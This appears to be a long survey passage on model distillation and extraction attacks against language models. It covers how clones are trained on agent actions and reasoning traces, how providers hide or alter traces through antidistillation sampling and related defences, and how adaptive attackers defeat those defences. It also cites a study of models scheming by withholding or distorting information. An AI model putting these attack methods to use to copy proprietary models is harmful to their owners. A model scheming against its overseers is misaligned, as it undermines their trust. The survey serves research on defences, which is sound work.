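Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, tested how much of an agent's ability passes to smaller models. The original was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a public model with 32 billion weights, and the clones were models from the same family with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They wanted to make cheap agents, not to test theft, but an attacker could use much the same procedure.

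At each step the original wrote a thought and a short program. The program could do calculations or search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and its result became part of the next state. The researchers collected one trajectory for each of 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems, and discarded the trajectories that ended in a wrong answer. The clones learned to reproduce the thoughts and programs but not the results, which come from the tools. An attacker would need the correct answers to filter the data this way, and a service that shows the thoughts.

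The researchers then gave the clones eight sets of questions, two of the same kind as the training data and six of other kinds. They counted correct final answers, requiring an exact match for mathematics and using GPT-4o-mini to grade factual questions.

| Clone size (billion weights) | Untrained, no tools | Untrained, with tools | Distilled, with tools | Gap recovered, tool baseline | Gap recovered, better baseline |
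|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 39% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 20.3 | 7.9 | 28.0 | 53% | 30% |
| 3 | 29.2 | 21.2 | 33.6 | 50% | 26% |
| 7 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 35% | 35% |

*Average percentage of correct answers, from Kang and colleagues. The original scored 46.0 with tools. The last two columns are calculated from these scores. One uses the untrained model with tools as the baseline, and the other uses whichever untrained score is higher.*

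The measured gain from training depends heavily on the baseline. Before training, the three smaller models often wrote programs that did not run, so giving them tools made them worse. On GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with large numbers, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.2% without tools and 25.8% with them. After training, it scored 64.2% with tools, a gain of 38.4 points over the untrained model with tools but only 4 points over the untrained model without them. Most of the larger gain came from no longer failing at the format, as it probably did in some of the earlier experiments on text models.

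Tools also change what a clone has to learn. The imitations of ChatGPT lacked facts that their training data didn't supply, but an agent can look facts up. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two linked facts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.8% after training on the original's written reasoning alone, 37.6% when it also received retrieved documents, and 43.0% as an agent that ran its own searches. The original scored 56.4% as an agent. More than two thirds of the clone's improvement came with the documents, which an attacker can get without the original.

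Two refinements raised the scores further. In the first, the researchers took the opening sentence of the original model's ordinary step-by-step solution to a task and made the model start with that sentence when it worked as an agent. This raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter clone from 39.9% to 42.3%, and the averages of the smaller clones by about one point. The technique is easiest to use on a service that lets customers write the first words of a reply, an option Anthropic has withdrawn for its newer models.

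In the other refinement, the clone generated eight versions of its next action at each step, discarded those whose code failed, and kept one that gave the most common result. This stops some mistakes before they can affect later steps. For the 3-billion-parameter clone, already trained with the first refinement, the method raised the average from 34.4% to 36.6% and doubled the number of problems solved from the AIME mathematics competition, from 7 to 14 out of 90. It required no further queries to the original, so a resistance test that gives the clone only one attempt at each step may underestimate what an attacker can achieve with the same query budget.

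Kang and colleagues mainly measured task success, which does not show how closely the clones followed the original's actions. They also counted failed programs, searches and tokens generated. Smaller clones searched less often and tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer, which suggests that they had learned how to use the search tool better than when to try again. The token counts reflect the computation needed to run a clone, not the resources needed to copy the original. Comparing how often a clone and the original still complete a task after a failed program or a useless search would measure recovery from errors directly.

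The agents had at most five steps per question. If errors were independent, a clone with 99% agreement per step would match the original agent on all five about 95% of the time, and even one with 90% agreement would do so 59% of the time. Errors have little chance to accumulate over five steps, so success rates on these questions can't be used to predict how the same clones would do on 100-step tasks.

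## Reasoning traces: what one more kind of output adds to a clone

Kang and colleagues' small agents learned from the original's written thoughts as well as its actions. A provider can withhold those thoughts, which make up most of the output of models that reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on mathematics competitions from 2024. GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, averaged 711 tokens per problem in total. DeepSeek publishes R1's traces, while OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its models' traces. An owner choosing between these policies needs to know how much a clone improves when it is trained on the traces as well as the answers.

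### Two clones from early 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller public models. It used ordinary fine-tuning to train them to reproduce about 600,000 reasoning examples and about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing. It had already discarded reasoning examples that ended in a wrong answer.

DeepSeek also tried to reach the same result without R1's outputs. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one clone, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This gives a no-access baseline, which most of the earlier experiments lacked.

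American researchers released s1 the same month. They fine-tuned the chat version of the same Qwen model on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Examples from the original | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's chat version | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | none | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
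| s1 | 1,000 from Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's distillation | 800,000, mostly from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1, for comparison | | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

*Percentage of problems solved, as reported by DeepSeek and the developers of s1. AIME and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests science.*

With the chat version as the baseline, DeepSeek's clone recovered 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA Diamond. With the reinforcement learning run as the baseline, the shares fall to 78%, 47% and 43%. The second baseline is demanding because an attacker would need a great deal of computing to reach it. DeepSeek trained the Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps. A similar run on its own base model used 512 attempts at problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Fine-tuning on 800,000 finished examples gave a better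 model than the Qwen run. DeepSeek's recipe for reinforcement learning was an early one, though, and a better recipe would raise the baseline.

In both cases, the number of training examples differs from the query budget. s1 first collected Gemini traces for about 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. It used trace length as one sign of difficulty, so it needed many of the traces before selecting. The clone solved 16 of the 30 problems in a year's AIME when trained on the whole collection, 15 when trained on the selected 1,000, and 11 when trained on 1,000 picked at random. The one-problem difference between the full and selected sets is not meaningful, and even the four-problem difference between the selected and random sets is weak evidence. An attacker who could recognise good questions in advance might manage with 1,000 queries, but s1 used about 59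 times as many.

Query counts also leave out the length of the replies. If R1's 600,000 reasoning examples were as long as its traces on the 2024 competitions, they would contain about 5.3 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an outsider would pay $53,000 for them, excluding discarded attempts. The same number of 711-token replies would cost about $4,300.

The score for s1 in the table also depends on budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes as a way of controlling how long the finished clone reasons. If the clone exceeds a limit, the operator inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and makes it answer. The operator can also make it continue reasoning when it would otherwise stop. With budget forcing, s1 solved 17 AIME problems instead of 15. The chat version had solved 8 and Gemini 18, so budget forcing raised the share of the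 gap recovered from 70% to 90% without further queries to Gemini.

### Whether the base model could already reason

A thousand examples seem far too few to teach competition mathematics, and *Continually self-improving AI* takes the result as evidence that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. *DeepSeek-R1* reaches a similar view after using reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, from its 671-billion-weight base model, with rewards for correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to R1's. During training it began to check its steps and try other routes, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

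If that is right, the traces mainly showed s1 when to use skills it already had. The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* describes research that suggests something similar. A team from IN.AI, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University found that base models already had core abilities such as correcting errors, and reinforcement learning seemed mostly to recombine them.

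The benchmark scores fit this explanation reasonably well. DeepSeek's clone closed less of the gap on science questions, which require more factual knowledge, than on AIME. Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT also reproduced its style but not its factual knowledge.

But the objection should give an owner little comfort, because it concerns where the clone's ability came from, which doesn't matter to a rival who sells the clone. The traces also brought out the latent ability better than reinforcement learning did. On the same 32-billion-weight base model, reinforcement learning reached 47.0% on AIME, while training on R1's traces reached 72.6%. Traces might add very little for an attacker who has a base model as large as DeepSeek's and the computing power to train it. They help most when an attacker has a decent public model but few other resources.

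The base model is also an imperfect baseline. DeepSeek says that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly, but that it did not add such material deliberately. Some of what researchers call latent ability may therefore have come from other companies' models.

An attacker can also train a clone on traces from a rival model instead. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the developers of s1 later replaced Gemini's traces with R1's. The damage from exposing a model's traces therefore depends on how much better they are than those anyone can already collect from a public model.

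### The same student with and without the traces

DeepSeek's clones and s1 were trained on reasoning and answers together, so their scores don't show how much each contributed. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, calls reasoning a prime target for copying because it reflects how a model reaches its output. This is a plausible reason for attackers to want the reasoning, but only a controlled comparison can show how much they gain from it.

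OpenAI made such a comparison in an internal study of computer security skills, which it described on 20 November 2026. It started every training run from the same pretrained student. It trained one version on the teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other on what a customer normally sees: the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the record of tool use.

The training tasks were programming and defensive security, according to *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, an article on the Spanish news site OKDIARIO. OpenAI wanted to know whether such harmless tasks also teach skills an attacker could use. If they do, a model's refusals do little to prevent copying, because the attacker never has to ask for anything dangerous.

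After supervised fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better on the security benchmarks. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that after this the exact-trace student was ahead only at the largest amount of computing tested, and that the other student was ahead at smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* is more favourable, saying that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets". An inference budget is the computing that a finished model may use on each test problem, not the number of queries its builder sent to the original.

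Both accounts report that the advantage persisted at the top of the range, but only OKDIARIO mentions that it reversed lower down. Neither gives a score, so readers can't tell how large the exact-trace student's lead was, or whether the reversal was larger than chance variation between runs.

The design is nevertheless better suited to the question than the earlier ones. If $S_{\text{trace}}(b)$ and $S_{\text{visible}}(b)$ are the two students' scores at inference budget $b$, the value of the extra output is

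$$\Delta(b)=S_{\text{trace}}(b)-S_{\text{visible}}(b)$$

The student's knowledge from pretraining and any improvement from learning the teacher's answers contribute to both scores, so they cancel out in the comparison. Better formatting probably inflated the gains of several earlier clones, but it could affect this comparison only if the two kinds of training data taught it differently.

OKDIARIO reports that $\Delta(b)$ was usually positive after fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it was negative at small budgets and positive at the largest. A plausible reason for the negative values is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, so it may reach a small budget's limit before it answers, as happened to one of the assistants that Huang and colleagues tested. A student trained on summaries would write less and lose less at small budgets. R1 used more than 18,000 tokens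 on the hardest competition problems, so a limit that hardly affects a concise model could cut off a clone of R1 before it finishes reasoning.

Reinforcement learning might also have reduced the difference by letting both students find useful ways of reasoning for themselves. The study in The Decoder trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models on long or short reasoning chains, and found that the long chains made subsequent reinforcement learning more effective. The two results can both be right, because a short chain differs from a summary with a tool record and the tests were different. Together they suggest that an evaluator should compare clones after the whole training process an attacker would use, since a lead after fine-tuning may grow or shrink later.

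OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results support this for an attacker who can use the largest inference budget, and that may well be the attacker a government worries about most. For a cheaper clone meant to run on small budgets, the reported result after reinforcement learning favors training on the summaries, even if the attacker also has the reasoning traces.

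### What a difference between students leaves out

The difference between the two students' scores measures what traces add, not how well either student copied the teacher. Suppose the untrained student scores 30 on a security test and the teacher scores 80. In one case, the student with visible outputs reaches 40 and the student with exact traces reaches 50. In another, they reach 68 and 78. Traces add 10 points both times, but with traces hidden, the attacker recovers 20% of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher in the first case and 76% in the second. An owner would have good reason to rely on hidden traces in the first case and very little in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires the absolute scores, which the press accounts don't give.

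The exact-trace student also gets far more training tokens from the same number of examples, because a trace can be many times as long as its summary. This hardly matters to an owner, since the trace's length is part of what the owner would be giving away, but it makes it harder to tell why the traces help. Adding summarised examples until the two sets had the same number of tokens would help separate the effect of the traces' content from the effect of their length. It would also show whether an attacker can make up for missing traces by sending more queries.

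Results with one pretrained student may not carry over to another. Krishna and colleagues' clones of text classifiers differed a lot when the attacker started from a different public model, and DeepSeek's experiments suggest that traces matter less for a large base model that can learn from its own attempts. A security benchmark may also depend on tools, which would make the visible record of tool use more useful than it is in mathematics.

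Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's comparison because they don't have the hidden traces. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to value the traces highly. Independent researchers could run a similar study on a model whose reasoning is public, such as R1. They could summarise its traces, train one student on the originals and one on the summaries, and report both scores at each query budget and inference budget. The result would show how common the reversal is, though it would not settle the matter for OpenAI's own models.

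### Learning from answers alone

Hiding a trace protects a model only to the extent that the remaining outputs are poor training data. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested the most restrictive case in mathematics, in which the attacker gets only the final answer. Jiang collected Qwen3-14B's replies to 10,000 prompts and used them to train two clones from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller public model from the same family. The clone trained on the full replies solved 67.8% of MATH-500, while the clone trained on replies with the reasoning removed solved 31.4%.

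On programming, by contrast, the clone trained without the explanations scored slightly higher than the clone trained with them, which reached 91.5% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. A finished program still contains every step of the solution, whereas a mathematics reply without its explanation might be just "42". Essays and written proofs also include the working, because that is what the customer is paying for.

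Jiang ran the original model with its separate reasoning stage switched off, so the 36-point fall in mathematics reflects the removal of the worked solution that an ordinary customer reads, not the hiding of a reasoning trace. A provider that hides the trace but prints a worked solution gives an attacker roughly what Jiang's more successful clone had.

Some of the fall may have occurred because training damaged the clone. Qwen's developers reported 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model both clones started from, on the larger test from which MATH-500 comes. Test conditions differ, but if that model would have scored anywhere near 75.5% in Jiang's setup, training made both clones worse at mathematics. Jiang divides the score of the clone trained on stripped replies by that of the clone trained on full ones. The resulting ratio, 0.46, cannot be used to detect a loss that both clones share.

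A student model can stop reasoning when it trains on answers alone. The cloud company Crusoe reports in *Preserving the trace* that reasoning models fine-tuned on data without reasoning stopped reasoning faster and more completely than its staff had expected. An attacker who notices this can change method, but Jiang tested only a "naive" attacker, who sends each prompt once and trains on the unedited reply.

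Bare answers are more useful as an answer key. The attacker's own model can write several solutions to each problem, and the attacker can then train it on those that reach the original's answer. Reinforcement learning like that used for R1-Zero does much the same thing on a larger scale. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) likewise describes distillation as a source of data for several stages of training.

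The original is then a source of labels, as Shafran and colleagues found for classifiers. The attacker doesn't need the original for published competition problems with known answers. For new problems, it saves the attacker from paying an expert, but its mistakes go into the answer key. Hiding the trace moves work from the owner's computers to the attacker's, because the clone must find solutions that it could otherwise have copied. The amount of extra work depends on how often the attacker's model finds a correct solution unaided. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, the attacker needs about ten attempts for each usable example. If it never succeeds, the answer key is useless and only worked solutions will help.

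Researchers have also built training sets from what a service shows its customers. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model that did not show customers its raw reasoning. They used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate the answers, producing 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a stored answer to a hard problem can be reused for later models, so the attacker pays for the query only once. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which covers the same investigation, adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

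Hiding reasoning traces therefore probably protects best against copying on tasks with short answers that the attacker's model can rarely reach on its own. When the output is code or a chain of tool calls, as in much of the security work in OpenAI's study, the output itself gives the customer much of the useful training data.

### What customers lose

The case against hiding reasoning traces is that honest customers lose them too. Customers who can read the trace may find the step where a calculation went wrong, or see that the model misread the question. If they get only a summary, they have to trust that it leaves out nothing important, and they usually still pay for the hidden tokens.

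When outside researchers can see only summaries of a model's reasoning, they lose a means of checking safety claims. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. Training reduced o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI acknowledged that the results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

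Providers can partly address this, since they can still read the traces themselves and give selected evaluators access. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning but still explain their answers when a customer has a legitimate reason to ask. Publishing a trace also doesn't guarantee transparency, because the trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. But that is a reason to check traces carefully, which outsiders can't do if the traces are hidden from them.

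The usual measures of a defence's side effects are likely to miss this one. Jiang, for example, estimates the harm to customers by how far the defence lowers the original's benchmark scores. MATH-500 marks only the final answer, so a service that gave correct answers with no working would lose no points.

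## Outputs altered to spoil a clone's training

Several research groups have tried changing the text of reasoning traces so that honest customers can still read them but a model trained on them learns less. They call this antidistillation. Watermarking also changes the text, but only so that the owner can recognise a clone later.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a method that several later groups have put to the test.

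### Choosing tokens that harm the learner

Antidistillation sampling changes the original's next-token probabilities before sampling each token. It favours tokens that are still plausible for the original but would make a clone trained on them worse at the task.

The provider can't know which model an attacker will train, so it estimates the harm on a stand-in, a small model called the proxy student. Let $\phi$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on reasoning traces set aside for this purpose. Let $g$ be the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights makes the proxy worse fastest. Now suppose the proxy takes one small training step on a token $v$ that follows the text $x$. The step makes $v$ more likely, and as a side effect it changes the loss in proportion to

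$$\big\langle g,\ \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(v\mid x)\big\rangle$$

where $p_\phi(v\mid x)$ is the probability the proxy gives to $v$. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree. A positive value means that training on $v$ makes the proxy worse.

Calculating this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, each time the original writes one token. But the same expression also gives the rate at which $\log p_\phi(v\mid x)$ rises as the weights move along $g$. Savani and colleagues therefore use two copies of the proxy. They move one a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, which makes it slightly worse at the task, and the other the same distance the opposite way, which makes it slightly better. The estimated harm of a token is

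$$\Delta(v\mid x)=\frac{\log p_{\phi+\epsilon g}(v\mid x)-\log p_{\phi-\epsilon g}(v\mid x)}{2\epsilon}$$

so a token scores high if the worse copy considers it more likely than the better copy does. Running each copy once scores the whole vocabulary. The provider then draws the next token with probability

$$q(v\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_M(v\mid x)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(v\mid x)\right)$$

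Here $p_M(v\mid x)$ is the probability the original gives to $v$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is, with higher values giving unlikely tokens a better chance. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary sampling.

If there are two candidate tokens, with $\tau=1$ and $\lambda\Delta$ equal to 0.7 for the first and 0 for the second, the rule roughly doubles the first token's odds, since $e^{0.7}\approx 2$. This raises the token's probability from 40% to 57% if the original gave it 40%, but only from 1% to 2% if the original gave it 1%. The rule therefore changes probabilities most where the original is undecided. Libon and colleagues measured this pattern, finding that the defence changed the most likely token more often where the original's probabilities were spread over many tokens.

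The two proxy runs require extra computation for every token. In the experiments, the proxy was about half the size of the original model, which roughly doubled the computation needed to write a reply. Savani and colleagues suggest using a much smaller proxy.

### Harm to a model the provider has never seen

The original model in these experiments had 7 billion weights and was one of the clones that DeepSeek had made from R1. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the attacker's model was Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from a different company. The defence could succeed only if tokens that harmed the proxy also harmed the attacker's model. Savani and colleagues used 70% of the training questions to collect traces for the clone and the other 30% to calculate $g$.

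The harm carried over to the clone, which became worse at the task as it trained on altered traces. Its loss on those traces fell as usual, so it was learning from them, but its loss on held-out traces rose.

At a light setting, the original's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% and the clone's from 65% to 56%. At a stronger setting, the original still reached 70%, but the clone scored below the untrained Llama model, so the performance gap recovered is negative. Savani and colleagues put worked examples in the untrained model's prompt to show it the answer format, so this no-access baseline accounts for format, unlike the baselines in many of the experiments on text models.

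### A curve against the original's own accuracy

Each setting of $\lambda$ gives an accuracy score for the clone and one for the original, and plotting the first against the second gives a curve. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) had already proposed a similar curve, which plots the attacker's benefit against ordinary users' benefit.

A clone's low score alone doesn't show that a defence is good, because any provider can spoil a clone by serving bad answers. An attacker would learn nothing from a model that replied at random, but nobody would pay to use it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) raised the strength of antidistillation sampling until the original had lost 86% of its accuracy. The clone did badly, which they attributed mainly to the original being a very bad teacher.

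Savani and colleagues therefore drew a second curve by raising the temperature. That also makes the original less accurate and its traces worse to learn from, but without aiming at clones. The defence's own contribution is the vertical distance between the two curves at the same accuracy $a$ of the original:

$$D(a)=C_{\text{temperature}}(a)-C_{\text{defence}}(a)$$

where each $C$ is the accuracy of a clone trained on the outputs in question.

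| Original's accuracy | Clone, higher temperature | Clone, antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 65% |
| 89% | 65% | 56% |
| 70% | slightly lower | about 40% lower, and below the untrained model |
| 20% | below the untrained model | no comparison reported |

*Results from Savani and colleagues. The comparison at 70% follows Libon and colleagues' account of the same defence.*

When altering the outputs lowers accuracy by one point, $D$ is 9 points. If the provider changed only the temperature, the original's accuracy would have to fall to 20% before the clone scored below the untrained model.

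Suppose a provider announces that its defence cut a clone's accuracy from 65% to 40%, while its own model's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. If raising the sampling temperature until the original model fell to 60% would have reduced the clone's accuracy to 42%, the defence contributed only 2 of the 25 points. The other 23 came from making the product worse, which readers could not tell from the announcement.

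Savani and colleagues added a stricter control that used random noise. They shuffled the method's penalties among the tokens and flipped some of their signs. This disturbs the original model's probabilities by the same amount, but the changes aren't designed to spoil a clone's training. They call this a strong baseline and report that the unshuffled penalties contained useful information beyond it.

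### What the horizontal axis leaves out

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much the alteration harms customers. Libon and colleagues print an altered reply to a question about how many minutes a man spends on his dog each day. The reply works out the right answer, 72, but it also contains the stray word "Palest" and then fills many lines with "xD". The test counts it as correct, so it doesn't lower the original model's score. A customer who wanted to follow the reasoning would probably still find the reply worse, and traces were altered rather than hidden for the sake of such customers.

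Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, recommend judging a defence jointly on how much an attacker can still learn, how much computation the replies take to generate, and how well the traces read. They built a simpler defence, Product-of-Experts, which combines the original model's probabilities with those of a proxy student and needs no gradients. On the GSM8K test of school mathematics, it took about 1.6 times as long as undefended generation, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest existing method. A judge model also rated its traces higher.

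Customers also have to ask again when an answer is wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability $a$, independently of the others, a customer needs $1/a$ attempts on average to get a right answer, which is 1.1 at 90% accuracy and 1.4 at 70%. At the same overall accuracy, the average is higher when some questions are harder than others. If the original answers half the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, its accuracy is still 70%, but customers need 1.6 attempts on average.

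Libon and colleagues use this number to set a test budget, which they call the matched-utility budget. They argue that an attacker should get at least as many queries per question as an honest customer would need. Under this budget, a stronger alteration gives the attacker more queries. They simulated an attacker with this budget, using the same models as Savani and colleagues, and found that the clone recovered nearly all its lost accuracy at the stronger settings. At one very strong setting, outside the range they consider practical, even a conservative estimate of the budget was more than four queries per question.

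The calculation assumes that whoever queries the model can tell a wrong answer from a right one. The simulated attacker could, because the benchmark includes an answer key. A customer with a new problem often can't and will leave with the wrong answer, which is worse than having to make a few extra queries.

### The classifier that could not teach

One defence of this type, the Nasty Teacher, had already failed. In *Undistillable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) described it as an image classifier meant to stop any other network from learning from it by distillation.

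When an ordinary classifier sees a cat, it might give 90% to "cat", 8% to "dog" and almost nothing to "truck". The small numbers help a clone, because they show that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. The Nasty Teacher keeps the right class on top and scrambles the rest. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, its training minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(M(x),y\big)-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M(x),A(x)\big)$$

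The first term is the usual error against the true label. The second term uses KL divergence to measure how far the classifier's probabilities are from those of an ordinary classifier $A$. Because this term is subtracted, a greater distance lowers the loss. The constant $\omega$ sets the weight of the second term.

A year later, in *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) successfully trained clones from the Nasty Teacher. After analysing the defence from two directions, they developed methods that increased what a clone learned by up to 68.63% on standard datasets. They also used what they learned from the attack to propose a better defence.

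Ma and colleagues aimed to protect against any student network, but an experiment can test only the students that are trained for it. The defence also scrambles the probabilities while deliberately leaving the winning label intact, so it does not stop an attacker who receives only labels, as in several of the attacks on prediction services.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Savani and colleagues' attacker sent each question once and trained on every response. Libon and colleagues used the same models, training method and 5,231 questions, but gave the attacker slightly more freedom. They ran the defence at five strengths, all of which left the original model at least 70% accurate.

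| What the attacker could do | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on the replies as received | below the untrained model at the stronger settings |
| Clean up the collected text first | above the untrained model at all five settings |
| Also send two queries per question | almost fully restored at the three lightest settings |
| Also choose how each reply begins, with more queries | almost fully restored at all five settings |

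*Results from Libon and colleagues. "Restored" means close to a clone trained on outputs from temperature sampling.*

The clean-up required no further queries and no knowledge of how the defence worked, and it was enough to reverse the most striking result in the original paper. Controlling how a reply begins added about 5 points at any given number of queries. Not every provider offers that option, so a defence that protects one company's service could do little for another's. Libon and colleagues did not look for the strongest possible attack, so a determined attacker may do better.

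Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The provider first chooses how to alter its replies, within a limit on how far they may depart from the original's normal ones. The attacker then decides how much weight each reply gets in training. If $v(x,y)$ is the value of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as a training example, they play for

$$\min_{\text{altered replies}}\ \max_{\text{training weights}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

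If a fixed function $v(x,y)$ gives the value of each training example, the provider's best strategy is to multiply the original model's probability for each reply by $\exp(-\lambda\, v(x,y))$ and rescale the results to sum to one. Antidistillation sampling approximates this one token at a time, using $\Delta$ as its estimate of $-v$.

The game also implies that defences should be tested against an attacker who gives more weight to the useful replies. Allouah and colleagues compared this attacker with a passive one, who weights every reply equally. Against leading defences on two mathematics benchmarks, the weighting attacker's clones scored roughly 50% higher, so a clone that scored 30% in the usual test would reach about 45%. Allouah and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what leaks, because the weighting required no additional queries and any more ambitious attacker could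 also use it. This test removed much of the apparent advantage of the more compute-intensive defences over Product-of-Experts.

Javaheri and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, clones trained on lightly or moderately altered traces did almost as well as clones trained on normal ones, and better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Even the lightest alteration they tried reduced the original model's accuracy by 10%, which they thought was too much for a real service.

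### Newer defences

Later methods alter the original model or rewrite its traces after it produces them. DOGe (2025) retrains only the original's last layer, to push its output probabilities as far as possible from a proxy student's. According to Allouah and colleagues, its developers did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes tuning an entire model to be hard to distil. The tuning barely affected the model's own scores. None of the seven reported for Gemma-3-12B fell, and the largest fall for Qwen3-8B was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the scores fell so little, a higher temperature is unlikely to explain any harm to the clones. But the clones learned by a method that compares the two models' token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The defence would need a separate test against attackers who have only text.

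Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, rewrite a trace after the original model has finished it. They remove the passages in which the model talks to itself and reorder its intermediate conclusions. They reason that people and models use traces differently, so a rewritten trace can keep its information for a reader and still be poor training material. They report that this disrupted distillation for clones of several sizes and types. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, also alter finished traces. Allouah and colleagues found that this second method could make traces considerably worse to read.

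In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods as easy to detect and bypass, and try to make their own alterations hard to spot. Their method draws on research showing that a few sentences in a trace have a disproportionate influence on the result. Clones trained on the altered traces did worse than clones trained on normal ones. However, concealment could create a new problem for customers, because alterations that attackers can't detect would also be hidden from anyone reading a trace to check whether the answer is sound.

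Papers proposing new defences have begun to include tests with adaptive attackers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes changing the style of the traces, and clones still did badly when an automatic paraphraser reworded the altered text before training. However, the paraphraser dates from 2023, and the paper calls this a legacy attack. Jiang tested nine configurations of other defences on three benchmarks, and most gave limited protection even against an attacker who simply trained on the replies.

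Companies have started to alter their products' outputs this way. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which showed that the service could add descriptions of fake tools to a session's hidden instructions and summarise the reasoning between tool calls. They warn that a defence designed without specifying the attacker it should stop can give providers and regulators a false sense of security, and may discourage work on better defences.

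### Whether a guarantee is possible

A proof could in principle cover attackers that nobody has thought of. For classifiers, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, state a limit on how closely any attacker, however adaptive, can reconstruct the true predictions from altered ones. But the limit applies to the recorded answers, not to the quality of a clone trained on them, and errors that differ from one answer to the next can partly cancel out in training. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* lists bounds on the trade-off between hindering attackers and serving users as an open problem.

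Other defences monitor queries for patterns that honest customers would not produce, and leave the outputs unchanged. Companies rely on such monitoring when they ban accounts for extraction. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Ari Karchmer studied how much security it can guarantee. Karchmer requires a defence to be complete, meaning that honest customers can use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it stops anyone who tries to extract the model.

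Karchmer proved that, for models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute, no efficient defence that screens queries can both block attackers and serve honest customers. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise, which is roughly that no fast method can recover a hidden string of bits from clues about it when some of the clues are wrong. If the assumption holds, an attacker can learn the model using queries that no efficient statistical test can distinguish from an honest customer's.

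The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but monitoring may still catch attackers who are careless or in a hurry. The theorem also covers only the pattern of the queries, so it doesn't apply to other evidence, such as a hundred accounts sharing one payment card.

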